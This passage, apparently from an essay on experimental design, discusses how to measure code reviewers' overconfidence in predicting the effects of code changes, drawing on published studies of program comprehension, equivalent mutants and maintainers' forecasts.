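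Twenty predictions give only a rough measure of one person's overconfidence. A reviewer with a long-run accuracy of 72 percent will get 13 or fewer out of 20 right nearly a third of the time, so an overconfidence of 0.07 could easily be bad luck. The experimenters would need to average over many reviewers.

Experimenters can't simply ask each reviewer more questions. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* measured overconfidence with 25 general-knowledge questions, and an earlier test used 34, but people can answer such questions quickly. Kaufman and Murali gave each programmer only ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. Experimenters who want 20 predictions from each reviewer might therefore need two sessions, or they could ask each reviewer for ten and recruit more people.

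### Is prediction a good measure of understanding?

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of measuring how hard code is to understand. Five professional engineers ranked eight short Java methods by difficulty, revising their rankings over three rounds as they read one another's reasons. Then 44 students worked through the same Java methods.

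The best match to the engineers' ranking was the time students took to work out what a method would return for a given input. Whether they got the answer right also matched the ranking fairly well. Students' own ratings were only weakly related to it, and questions about syntax, such as how many loops a method has, were useless or worse.

This supports asking reviewers for predictions rather than relying on their self-ratings, and perhaps also timing each prediction. The support is indirect because the study ranked pieces of code, not people, and a measure that identifies the hardest of eight methods may not show which reviewer understands them best.

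A reviewer can also predict correctly for the wrong reason, as Newton did with the dice, so the experimenters should mark the explanations too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) checked developers' explanations of their solutions against the code they had committed, and separately assessed how well they could describe their own approach and decisions. A reviewer may remember clearly how she reviewed the refund code and still be wrong about what it does.

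### Which changes to include

A test of only changes with visible effects would be too easy, because people seem to find it harder to recognise that a change does nothing. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) studied university students playing a game in which some players alter a program and others write tests to detect the alterations. For two of the programs, players had to say whether they intended each alteration to affect what the program does. They were correct for 92 or 93 percent of the alterations that did, but only 54 to 64 percent of those that didn't. In an older experiment that the paper cites, competent programmers working with Cobol programs misjudged 12 percent of the changes that had an effect and 33 percent of those that didn't.

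The game also shows how much the choice of programs matters. When opponents challenged an alteration, the player who made it could concede that it had no effect. Of 1,000 such concessions, 658 were wrong, but 551 of those came from just two of the ten programs. On the other eight, 194 of 301 concessions were right. The overall error rate may also exaggerate how badly people judge effects, because players may have conceded just to get on with the game.

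Kaufman and Murali balanced correct and incorrect assertions, and the shop test could likewise use equal numbers of changes that do and don't affect the outcome. The reviewers should know about this balance. Otherwise, if only one change in twenty affects refunds in their normal work, they may sensibly predict "no effect" most of the time, which would make them look overconfident on the test.

The mix also determines how well someone could do without understanding anything. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002, *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*) followed 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company as each began a real task. Before starting, the maintainers said whether they knew how to solve it, and the researchers urged them to say yes only if the risk of major unexpected problems was very low. The researchers counted 31 of the answers as correct predictions, 10 as too optimistic and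 13 as too pessimistic.

Only 18 of the tasks ran into major problems, however, so someone who predicted no problems every time would have been right 36 times. The maintainers' confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks would have major problems. These arose in 10 of the 33 tasks they felt sure about (30 percent) and in 8 of the other 21 (38 percent). More experienced maintainers didn't predict any better, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest that a lack of useful feedback may be an important reason. Some of the problems had little to do with code, such as customers changing their requirements, so the study can't show how well the maintainers understood the software itself.

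The difficulty of the changes also affects the scores. A reviewer who gives every prediction 80 percent confidence is underconfident by 10 percentage points on easy changes, where she gets 90 percent right, and overconfident by 20 points on hard ones, where she gets 60 percent right. Researchers should therefore compare groups only on the same changes, and report results for easy and hard changes separately.

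A change that looks small can have effects that are hard to predict. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) had programmers predict the exact output of ten short Python programs, each written in slightly different versions. Seemingly trivial differences between versions had large effects on how often people were right. Experience usually helped, but it could hurt when a program broke the reader's expectations about which lines belonged together.

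An experimenter who picks changes by hand may choose too many traps like these, and would do better to draw changes at random from a large pool. *Neural Change Prediction* (Plein, Zidane and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a pool automatically. The software makes thousands of small alterations to a program, runs each version, and records how the output differs from the original, so the correct prediction for each change is known. The study used these results to train AI models to predict the effects of changes, and didn't test people. Random alterations may differ from the changes reviewers normally see, so the pool should include some from the shop's own history.

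### Nearby and distant effects

Existing questions about changes mostly give people a particular piece of code to start from. Balepur and colleagues showed students the function that drew their game board and asked what would happen if its loop skipped the last row. Qiao and colleagues also named the block in their questions about removing code. But a reviewer also has to find the connected code herself.

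Experienced developers seem to miss many such connections. *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) reports a four-year study of an industrial project whose developers predicted which classes (units of code) they would have to alter to meet new requirements. Most of the classes they named did change, but so did many others. The developers were also unaware of their strengths and weaknesses at prediction. Predicting what will need to change differs from predicting what a change will do, but both depend on knowing which parts of a program affect one another.

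The test should therefore include both kinds of effect and score them separately. Suppose a reviewer is 80 percent sure of every prediction and gets nine out of ten right about discounts but only five out of ten about refunds. Overall, she is overconfident by 10 percentage points, but the separate scores show that she is underconfident by 10 points about the discount code in front of her and overconfident by 30 points about the refund code she can't see.

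Asking directly about refunds also reveals that refunds might be affected. The experimenters could instead list ten features of the shop and ask for the probability that each will behave differently after the change. The same scores work, because someone who gives refunds a 10 percent chance of changing is 90 percent confident that they won't. A reviewer who doesn't know that refunds depend on the discount code would give them a low probability of changing, and she would get a worse Brier score if they did change.

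### Whether reviewers may run the code

If reviewers can run the changed shop code and return an item, they can see the refund instead of predicting it. But they can run code at work, so a test that only allows reading may make them look less reliable than they are.

Letting reviewers run the original shop and its existing tests, but not the changed version, is a reasonable compromise for measuring understanding. They could then find out how refunds work now, but would still have to predict how the new rounding rule would change those refunds.

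A separate group of reviewers could use everything they normally have, including the changed code and AI tools, but with too little time to check everything. Their scores would show how far to trust a reviewer's approval in practice. If they tested the discount, never tried a refund and were still 95 percent sure that refunds would stay the same, the experimenters would know that the tools weren't enough.
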